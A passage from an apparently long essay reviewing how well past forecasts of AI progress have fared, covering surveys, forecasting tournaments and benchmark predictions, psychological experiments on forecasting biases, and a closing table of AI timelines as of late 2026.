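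Since then the revisions have gone both ways. The forecast date for the stricter question moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026). Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the delay to disappointment with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers had hoped that training on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, would carry over to messier tasks such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the gains came from letting the models think for longer, which could not continue at the same pace without many more chips. Wiblin is not confident in this explanation, because companies had always found something else to scale up when one method reached its limits.

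By mid-2026 the date on Metaculus was three years earlier again, and by November it was April 2030. Metaculus also showed April 2030 in early 2025, although Wiblin gives July 2031 for the start of that year, so the date can evidently shift by a year or more within a short time. The forecasters allow for such shifts. In mid-2026 the middle half of their range for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036, which includes every median since the start of 2025.

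## Expert panels and surveys on AI progress

Unlike Metaculus, where users choose which questions to answer, several organisations have asked selected groups a fixed list of questions about AI, and some of the answers can now be graded. Most of the graded forecasts were for one to three years ahead, and the longest was for about six, so they are only indirect evidence about horizons of ten years or more. But they come from researchers and proven forecasters, and they cover years in which AI improved very quickly.

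### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 took part. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports when these researchers expected AI to reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. A milestone counted as reached once one of the best-funded labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. The researchers expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 within ten years.

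Levermore (2023) graded the survey's milestones in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. To allow labs a year to build what had become feasible, Levermore compared what they had publicly achieved by then with the forecasts for five and a half years. The forecasts implied that labs would reach about nine milestones, and Levermore judged that they had reached ten. The forecasts therefore underpredicted progress by about 2 percentage points, which is practically no bias.

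Errors in opposite directions produced this balance, as some of the milestones show.

| Milestone | Even odds by | Feasible by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Yes |
| Win at Angry Birds | 2020 | No |
| Win at StarCraft | 2021 | No |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 2021 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well as people | Late 2021 | No |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2026 | Yes |
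| Write good Python code | 2026 | Yes |
| Generate video from a photograph | 2026 | Yes |

The researchers had given eight milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by the cut-off. Labs reached four of them and missed three involving video games and one involving laundry. The forecasts implied that labs would reach about four of the remaining 24 milestones, and labs reached six, each with a median forecast date of 2026. Progress on text and code was faster than the researchers expected, while progress on games and robotics was slower.

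Games may have lagged because few labs were trying. AI Impacts had told the researchers to ignore whether a lab would choose to do a task, but Levermore could count only what labs had done and announced. Levermore therefore thinks the count of ten is probably too low, and puts the true number between 7 and 15. If it were 15, the researchers would have underpredicted by about 18 points, and if it were 7, they would have overpredicted by about 7 points.

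Levermore also calculated a Brier score of 0.21 and concluded that the researchers had done a fairly good job. That is a little generous, because someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would happen could have matched the score by answering 31% every time. Better evidence is that shuffling the forecasts among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of what would come first. Moving every date 1.2 times further away or closer also worsened the score, which suggests that the dates had no strong overall bias. However, this test partly measures Levermore's rounding of most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. For example, stretching a five-year date to six years cuts its probability at the cut-off from 50% to 10%.

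The survey's median forecasts put fifteen milestones ten years away, in mid-2026. Labs had reached six of them by early 2023. Two of the other nine, speech that listeners cannot tell from a human reader's and convincing imitations of a pop star's songs, are very probably feasible by now. That would make eight, just over half, and good median forecasts should see about half of the milestones reached by the forecast date. So the ten-year forecasts look about right or somewhat too slow.

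Whether a milestone came early also depends on how one combines the survey answers. Levermore used the median answer from respondents whom AI Impacts had asked to name a year, which was 2023 for AI writing a good high-school essay. Grace and colleagues combined these answers with those of respondents who had given the probability for a fixed number of years, and got 2026. Chatbots were writing passable school essays by 2023, so the forecast was either on time or three years too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which grades the same list by date, says AI won at poker in 2019, exactly when forecast, and explained its own moves in a game in 2022, four years earlier than forecast.

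### How far the dates moved

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and again in autumn 2023, when 2,778 researchers replied, 15% of those it contacted. In each round it also asked about two much larger developments, the point at which unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the point at which machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The table gives the dates from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

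| Survey | Every task: 10% chance | Every task: 50% chance | Every occupation: 10% chance | Every occupation: 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In the six years to 2022, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved one year earlier. Over the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved thirteen years earlier. Forecasts for nearer milestones changed less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier.

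If the researchers surveyed in 2023 were better informed, those surveyed in 2016 and 2022 expected too little change. But these dates are weak evidence, because the answers depend so much on the wording of the question. Doing every task seems to require much the same as doing every occupation, yet the 2023 researchers expected machines to reach the second 69 years after the first, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. In the same survey, people asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities in fixed years put it 34 years away. The shift since 2022 is harder to explain by wording, because AI Impacts used both forms of the question each time. Even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the 37 years implied by the 2022 answers as a whole.

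A separate 2019 survey included some of the people who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their combined forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many nearer milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. Evidently, AI researchers do not consistently treat faster progress on particular tasks as a reason to expect human-level AI sooner.

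### The Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

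On AI both groups expected too little. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
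| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the probabilities each group gave to AI doing at least this well, a well-calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many questions. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated group would average as low as the superforecasters did about once in a thousand tries, and as low as the experts did about once in 25. But the questions are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models drove all four results. If the results were perfectly correlated, the chances would rise to about one in ten for the superforecasters' average and one in four for the experts'.

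The olympiad question is also the least fair of the four. The institute asked in which year AI would win gold, so if AI had not yet won, the question would still be open and would not have been counted. Without this question, the averages rise to about 12% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts, which is still evidence that both groups were too cautious.

The same superforecasters and experts expected far too much progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount. The hydrogen error is consistent with the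 doubts about forecasting the cost of electrolysers. Air capture grows only as fast as somebody pays to build plants, whereas a new AI model can raise a test score within a day of its release.

The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate. The experts' forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, so neither expecting more change nor expecting less was better in general.

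Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the no-change rule is hard to beat on those. That rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

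The institute had hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust by checking whose short-range forecasts were right. It found almost no relationship between how accurately participants had forecast the 38 questions and how worried they were about catastrophes by 2100.

### Test scores a year ahead

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025, and 421 people responded. They were not a representative sample, except perhaps of people who worry about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the organisers. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

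| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems, with 1 as the human expert's score | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple jobs on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

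These are good forecasts. Two were almost exact, two were too low, and only the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Some forecasters had expected labs to keep quiet about high Cybench scores, since a model that hacks well attracts scrutiny. With SWE-bench, many argued that scores would climb quickly to the benchmark's natural ceiling. But when Epoch AI looked at all the models it had run, 13% of the problems had not been solved by any of them. A forecast of 88% therefore required a single model to solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined.

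The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI's announcement raised the best score from 2% to about 24%, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this was already higher than earlier participants had expected for the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the earlier participants' median about 30 points too low, which would be about 11%, and the later participants' median about 10 points too high. The published median of 40% was close because it combined the earlier group's low forecasts with the high forecasts of a larger group that had just seen the score jump.

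Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is close to good calibration and much better than what Dillon and Prieto found on Metaculus. But only about a third of participants gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

The AI Futures Project, a small group, published a bolder forecast in April 2025. Its scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI take over AI research and become superhuman during 2027. The group graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something forecast for a year ahead arrives after about eighteen months.

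The group got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Giving equal weight to each of its 15 numerical predictions would have produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which the group considered less informative. Progress was slower than forecast by all of these measures. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as forecast.

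For one important measure, the forecast's accuracy depends on which version one uses. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of coding task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Progress on this measure ran at 0.66 times the pace of the graph the forecasters had shared, which contained an error, but 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario. Most of the qualitative predictions also held up, such as that software agents would impress people but often bungle their tasks. The forecasters concede that some of these predictions were easy and that a few were already true when published.

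The newest forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed monthly since June 2025. Its members include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of leading AI companies. Nearly all its questions concern 2026, 2030 or 2040, so few can be graded yet. One exception is a question about the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

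The error is real but smaller than "five years early" suggests. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The best models had each solved one, though not the same one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and the question counts the best result on any set, so one lucky set can raise the result. Experts who had allowed for this would have forecast a higher number without expecting faster progress.

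### Millennium Prize problems

The surveyed groups made their largest error on mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher gave AI even odds of proving theorems good enough for top journals within fifty years. By 2023 the estimate for a similar milestone had fallen to 22 years. Researchers that year also estimated that AI would take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, with no further human input. The expert panel was less cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

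AI did both within about a year. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem within 88 hours of starting on 28 August 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean (a language for computer-checked proofs) and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

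Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. His proof easily meets the panel's standard of substantial assistance, but it fails the 2023 survey's condition of no further human input. The Navier–Stokes proof comes much closer to meeting that condition.

A 60% chance spread evenly over fifteen years is about 6% a year, and experts who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year a lower chance. So the panel was surprised, though an outcome with a 6% chance is not extraordinary. The researchers' forecast of 2050 looks much worse. These errors and Metaculus users' error about the next solution all concern the same burst of progress in AI mathematics, so they count as one surprise rather than three.

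On average, the panel's experts gave a 28% chance to a scenario in which AI progress slows sharply and the systems of 2030 are little better than those of 2025. They gave 23% to the fastest of the three scenarios. The panel will judge the outcome in 2030, but the slow scenario already looks hard to reconcile with what AI did in mathematics in 2026.

### Ability and its effects

People who follow AI often suspect that forecasters underpredict its capabilities and overpredict its effects on the world. Epoch AI cites a remark by Dwarkesh, a podcaster, that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Prieto's Metaculus results split in a similar way. Both sets of 2025 forecasts included effects outside the lab, so they allow a rough test of this suspicion.

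| Forecast for 2025 | Source | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | *AI 2027* | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation at $500 billion | *AI 2027* | June | October |
| Americans who name computers and technology as the country's most important problem | AI Digest survey | 2% | 0.625% |

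The AI Digest participants expected faster progress than almost anyone, but AI companies' revenue was still nearly twice what the participants forecast. This contradicts the suspicion that such forecasts overpredict change. Participants were also most overconfident about revenue, since only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the actual figure.

About half of this error came from an outdated starting point. The organisers told participants that the three companies' combined revenue rate was $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but by the end of that year the rate was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the number participants saw. Applying that multiple to the newer number gives about $22 billion, which is still about $8 billion too low because revenue grew faster than they forecast. It grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many participants had written that they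 were extending a trend of doubling or tripling.

By contrast, participants overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. About 0.4% of Americans named technology as the top problem in late 2024. Participants expected that share to rise by about 1.6 points, to about 2%, but it rose by only about 0.2 points. Epoch AI suspects that people chose round numbers, and 2% is the next round number after 1%. Still, some forecast 5% or more because they expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public during 2025.

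*AI 2027* also overpredicted how much AI would speed up AI companies' own research. The forecasters later decided that they had misjudged the speedup at the time of writing more than how fast it would grow. After they published, METR reported a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The group then lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. In a later comment, AI Futures Project (2026) called its grade on this point arguably too harsh, because AI did become more helpful over the year.

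AI Digest asked participants whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are during 2025. The median forecasts of a rise were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants had doubted that a model could give a novice real help in making such a weapon. All three ratings rose, and OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion. However, OpenAI decides these ratings itself and may raise one as a precaution, so the three rises are weaker evidence of underprediction than three test scores would be.

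The record therefore does not support a general rule that effects lag behind forecasts. AI sales grew faster than even enthusiasts expected, while changes in public opinion and measurable gains in researchers' output came more slowly. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since companies may pay for tools they are only trying out, but it is hard to see how it could grow nearly fivefold in a year if AI were of little use to its buyers.

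On test scores, the direction of the error seems to depend on who was forecasting. The superforecasters of 2022 and the broad expert panel of 2025 predicted scores that were too low, AI Digest's readers were about right, and *AI 2027* predicted scores that were too high. The forecasts were made at different times and for different questions, so the comparison is loose. SWE-bench Verified is the only measure that two of them predicted, and both predictions were too high.

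AI Digest's readers forecast AI benchmarks accurately, but this doesn't show that they are also right about the long run. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that their accuracy would "naively" put AI on track to do every task by 2030, their median date. But participants who expected this after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree about how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers.

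## Experiments on why forecasts miss

The record of past forecasts shows how far they missed, but seldom why. Psychologists have run experiments on how people judge the chances and dates of future events. Some of the habits they found make people expect too much change, some make them expect too little, and one does either, depending on how far ahead people are forecasting. Nobody appears to have run these experiments on technology forecasts ten or more years ahead, so applying the results to past forecasts is an inference.

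### Stories with a cause in them

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the pull of a few high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because any future that contains both contains the suspension. This error, called the *conjunction effect*, also appeared among 245 Canadian students, who put the chance of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America at 2.2% and the chance of such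 a flood caused by a Californian earthquake at 3.1%.

The added detail misleads people most when it supplies a cause. In another of their experiments, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, only 29% of 90 students made the same kind of mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first estimate how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred, which is easier than estimating the chance of both, and then adjust that estimate too little.

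Technology forecasts often include a cause along with the outcome. "Cheap batteries will make electric aircraft common by 2040" can sound more likely than "electric aircraft will be common by 2040", although it can fail in more ways. People who judge the detailed version will tend to overpredict.

However, the experiment does not show which group was further from the truth. Analysts who read only about a break in relations may not have thought of Poland, and could reasonably have raised their estimate once reminded of it. If so, 0.14% was too low because they had overlooked that possibility. The two answers are inconsistent, but that alone does not prove overprediction.

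Tetlock's exercises with political experts are better evidence of inflation. Consultants often advise businesses to imagine a wide range of futures as a cure for overconfidence, and Tetlock tried this on questions about the break-up of Canada and the Japanese economy. According to Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

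Only one of those outcomes could occur, so the probabilities added up to 58 points too many whatever happened to Canada. With four outcomes, for example, each probability would be too high by an average of 14.5 points. The exercise also raised the probabilities of events that then did not happen. The experts most affected were specialists in the subject who were also foxes, Tetlock's term for open-minded thinkers. Those who reasoned from one big theory, his hedgehogs, dismissed the odd futures and so avoided the error, although foxes forecast better in most of his other work.

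A panel that works through hundreds of possible inventions is doing something similar, but adding up its probabilities won't reveal the error, because inventions such as fusion power and household robots can both arrive and their probabilities need not total 100%. The Good Judgment Project later warned some of its forecasters against overpredicting change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%. It gave the warning along with several other lessons, so any gain in their accuracy doesn't show how much the warning helped.

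### Plans without past delays

People who have often finished late still expect to finish the next job on time, an error Kahneman and Tversky named the *planning fallacy*. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The 33 who finished before data collection ended had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. These averages leave out the other four students, who were still working two semesters later, just as Mullins's average timing error leaves out the events that had not happened. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished by then.

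In another study, 101 students predicted when they would finish a piece of academic work, a household job or both. For academic work, they were on average 74% sure of meeting their dates, but 37% did. By the measure used in earlier sections, they overpredicted by 37 percentage points for academic work and 27 for household jobs. The forecasts were still informative, because students who predicted later dates tended to finish later.

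Buehler and colleagues then had 78 students think aloud while predicting. Plans for the task took up 71% of their thoughts, past experience about 7% and possible problems 3%. In another experiment, 123 students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who got no reminder of the past were 1.3 days too optimistic, and those who only recalled when they usually finished were still a day too optimistic. The bias fell to 0.1 days only among students who also had to describe how their usual problems could make them finish at their usual time. Their individual errors were no smaller, but their predictions were too late as often as too early. Similarly, lowering every technology forecast by a fixed amount improves the average but doesn't show which forecasts were wrong.

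*Backward planning* notes that researchers have since found the basic error in many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks. Buehler and colleagues describe an older study that found it in engineers' predictions of when overhauls of power station equipment would end. Such overhauls are somewhat closer to technology than a thesis is.

Under the planning fallacy, the people building a technology should name dates that are too early, but outsiders need not. Buehler and colleagues told 123 other students about someone doing the computer assignment and asked when that person would finish. These observers guessed 1.7 days too late, while the people doing the work had guessed 1.3 days too early. Carmakers' dates for driverless cars were also too early. Wilbur Wright was a builder too, yet he guessed about forty-eight years too late, but he did not yet know how to make a flying machine work. Students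 know how to write a thesis, so experiments on them may apply to engineering projects and have little bearing on discoveries.

### Growth that keeps multiplying

Underestimating exponential growth makes forecasts underpredict change. In experiments published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over successive years, and asked for its value five years after the last figure. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so at the same rate the index would reach about 22,000. Around two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of that.

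Later researchers found that people also underestimate exponential growth outside the laboratory. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman showed that American households underestimate how fast compound interest grows. In March 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues found that many Americans thought coronavirus cases were growing roughly linearly, and that explaining exponential growth to people reduced the error.

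If a quantity doubles every two years and a forecaster adds last year's rise again each year, the forecast's error grows steeply with the horizon.

| Years ahead | Actual value | Straight-line forecast | Forecast as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 159 | 79% |
| 5 | 566 | 246 | 44% |
| 10 | 3,200 | 393 | 12% |

A planner might not notice the error at two years. At ten years the forecast is too low by a factor of eight.

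The solar projections look like a case of underestimating compound growth, but they are weak evidence for it because the modellers deliberately capped the growth. This error leads to underprediction only while the growth continues. The officials who forecast American energy use in 1972 compounded correctly, but their forecast was twice the actual figure because the growth slowed.

### The same answer for a short and a long wait

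A forecaster who ignores how far ahead a forecast looks can err in both directions. In 2012 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues in the Good Judgment Project asked some forecasters whether Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall within three months, and others whether it would fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave a 40% chance for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. The ordinary forecasters apparently weighed the arguments for and against a collapse but paid little attention to the time allowed, while the superforecasters accounted for it. This case is unusually extreme, as ordinary forecasters responded somewhat to the time span on other questions.

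If the chance of an event in one period is $f$, and it stays the same from period to period, the chance that the event happens within $T$ periods is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^T$$

By this formula, a 40% chance over three months implies 64% over six. The superforecasters' 15% implies 28%, close to the 24% they gave. Assad's government fell in December 2024, almost thirteen years later.

Suppose an event has a constant risk that gives it a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and a forecaster answers 40% no matter how long a period the question covers.

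| Period | True chance | Forecast | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13% | 40% | +27 |
| 5 years | 29% | 40% | +11 |
| 10 years | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| 25 years | 82% | 40% | −42 |

The forecaster overpredicts over short periods and underpredicts over long ones, switching at a little over seven years. Dillon found the opposite pattern on PredictionBook, where overprediction was larger beyond a year than within it. Insensitivity to time alone cannot explain that gap, although the questions at each horizon also differed.

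This is the only habit that researchers have tested on real forecasts reaching 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues found that their experts did allow for time. Forecasts about nuclear powers and borders rose by an average of 4 points between the 5-year and 10-year horizons, and by another 8 points between 10 and 25 years. The compounding formula fitted these answers better than simple addition, but it still differed from them by about 8 points on average.

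The 34 people who forecast in 1997 also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares their average answers with what their 10-year figures would imply if the risk stayed constant.

| Horizon | Proliferation specialists | Implied by their 10-year answer | Other forecasters | Implied by their 10-year answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
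| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' answers follow the formula closely, while the other forecasters' answers rise far too slowly. Part of that shortfall comes from averaging. A person who starts at 50% has little room to rise, so if a few people in a group start very high, the group's average will be lower than the formula gives, even if everyone compounds correctly. The groups are also small, with 11 specialists and 23 others.

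### Steps and routes

Some technologies need many things to go right. If a project has ten required steps, and each has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all ten succeed is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A forecaster who calls the whole project very likely because each step is very likely will greatly overestimate its chance of success.

Other goals can be reached by any of several routes. If five independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. A forecaster who dismisses the goal because each route looks unpromising will underpredict change.

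Maya Bar-Hillel tested both errors in 1973 with bets on coloured marbles. People preferred to bet on drawing red seven times running from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, over a single draw from a half-red bag, which has a 50% chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that forecasts based on scenarios are biased towards outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over equally likely outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways.

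The two errors can occur together. If a goal has five independent routes, each with ten steps that are each 90% likely to succeed, the goal has an 88% chance of being reached, though each route will probably fail. The ISDN network that Japan's 1992 panel expected was one route to worldwide digital communication. The panel overpredicted the network, but a forecaster who doubted worldwide digital communication because ISDN looked unlikely would have underpredicted.

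Real steps and routes are seldom independent. If one breakthrough would make all ten steps achievable, the chance that all of them succeed is closer to 90% than to 35%. If all five routes depend on the same missing material, the chance that at least one works is closer to 20% than to 67%. The arithmetic also covers only the routes the forecaster knows about. When Szilard first thought of a chain reaction, nobody knew that uranium could sustain one.

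### Who writes the questions and who gains

Some causes of error, such as the choice of questions, are separate from how a forecaster reasons. People write questions about striking events, most of which do not happen. This creates overprediction only if forecasters fail to allow for it. Someone who knows that about 30% of a site's questions resolve yes can start from 30%. No experiment seems to have varied how people choose questions while holding everything else fixed.

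The choice of cases can still change the size of a measured bias. Tetlock and colleagues note that they could easily have lowered the rate of change by including every country in the world. Their two lists of 21 candidates each for nuclear status produced five changes in 25 years, or 12%, and the forecasters overpredicted by 6 points. With 200 countries on each list, about 1% would have changed. If the forecasters had given the added countries no chance, the bias would have been about 0.6 points, even though they would have overestimated the number of new nuclear powers by just as much. As a partial remedy, the researchers propose that people with opposing views take turns nominating questions meant to expose each other's errors.

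In 1957, the Sydney Opera House was expected to be finished in early 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Buehler and colleagues remark that supporters of such projects may deliberately give optimistic estimates to win political approval. We therefore cannot tell from a delay alone whether a project's sponsors misled the public or believed their own forecast.

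The experiments show that honest optimism and mistakes in reasoning are enough to cause errors. Buehler and colleagues told some students that the study would compare their predictions with their actual finishing times, and these students were as optimistic as the rest. Tversky and Kahneman had students bet on sequences of die rolls. One popular sequence was the same as another option but with an extra roll at the start, so it could not be the more likely of the two. It was chosen by 65% of students with $25 at stake and 62% with nothing at stake. Better incentives alone may therefore not remove overprediction, though neither experiment gave anyone a reason to exaggerate.

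The evidence that promoters exaggerate is that poor forecasts came from organisations such as the Atomic Energy Commission and companies selling cultured meat. Tetlock's specialists did not overstate the spread of nuclear weapons more than other forecasters did, but they answered anonymously and had nothing to advertise. Comparing the dates people give in public with those they give in private would test this more directly. Incentives may also favour late dates, if Rutherford really did play down atomic energy because he feared it.

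### What a test on technology forecasts would need

The conjunction questions concerned events less than two years ahead, the students' tasks took days or months, and Wagenaar and Sagaria's pollution index was invented. Only the research on time spans followed real forecasts for decades, and it was about nuclear weapons and national borders. Muehlhauser found that hardly any studies of long-range forecasting allow confident conclusions about what made forecasts accurate, mainly because nobody had assigned forecasters to different methods at random. For example, the late arrival of driverless cars could be explained by the planning fallacy, the companies' need for investors or the appeal of a neat story about the steps involved, and the record gives no way to tell these explanations apart.

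Researchers could test some of these causes on technology without waiting decades. They could ask randomly assigned groups about the same invention, giving only some groups a story of how it arrives, or asking each group to forecast 5, 10 or 25 years ahead. Contradictory answers would show up at once, as they did in Istanbul, but researchers would have to wait until the deadline to learn which answer was nearer the truth.

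## What the record implies for AI timelines

Forecasts like AI timelines have often been wrong. How far to discount a timeline depends a lot on which one it is, because current timelines differ by more than two decades.

### Timelines at the end of 2026

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that replaces all of a company's AI researchers | Likely during 2027 |
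| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, November 2026 | General AI, including assembling a model car | Median of April 2030 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | General AI for non-physical work | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median of 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | General AI for non-physical work | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median of 2050 |

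The earliest dates come from the group behind *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would prefer AI alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The simpler methods put the date between July 2027 and mid-2028, while the full model, restricted to runs that match the latest evidence, gives February 2027.

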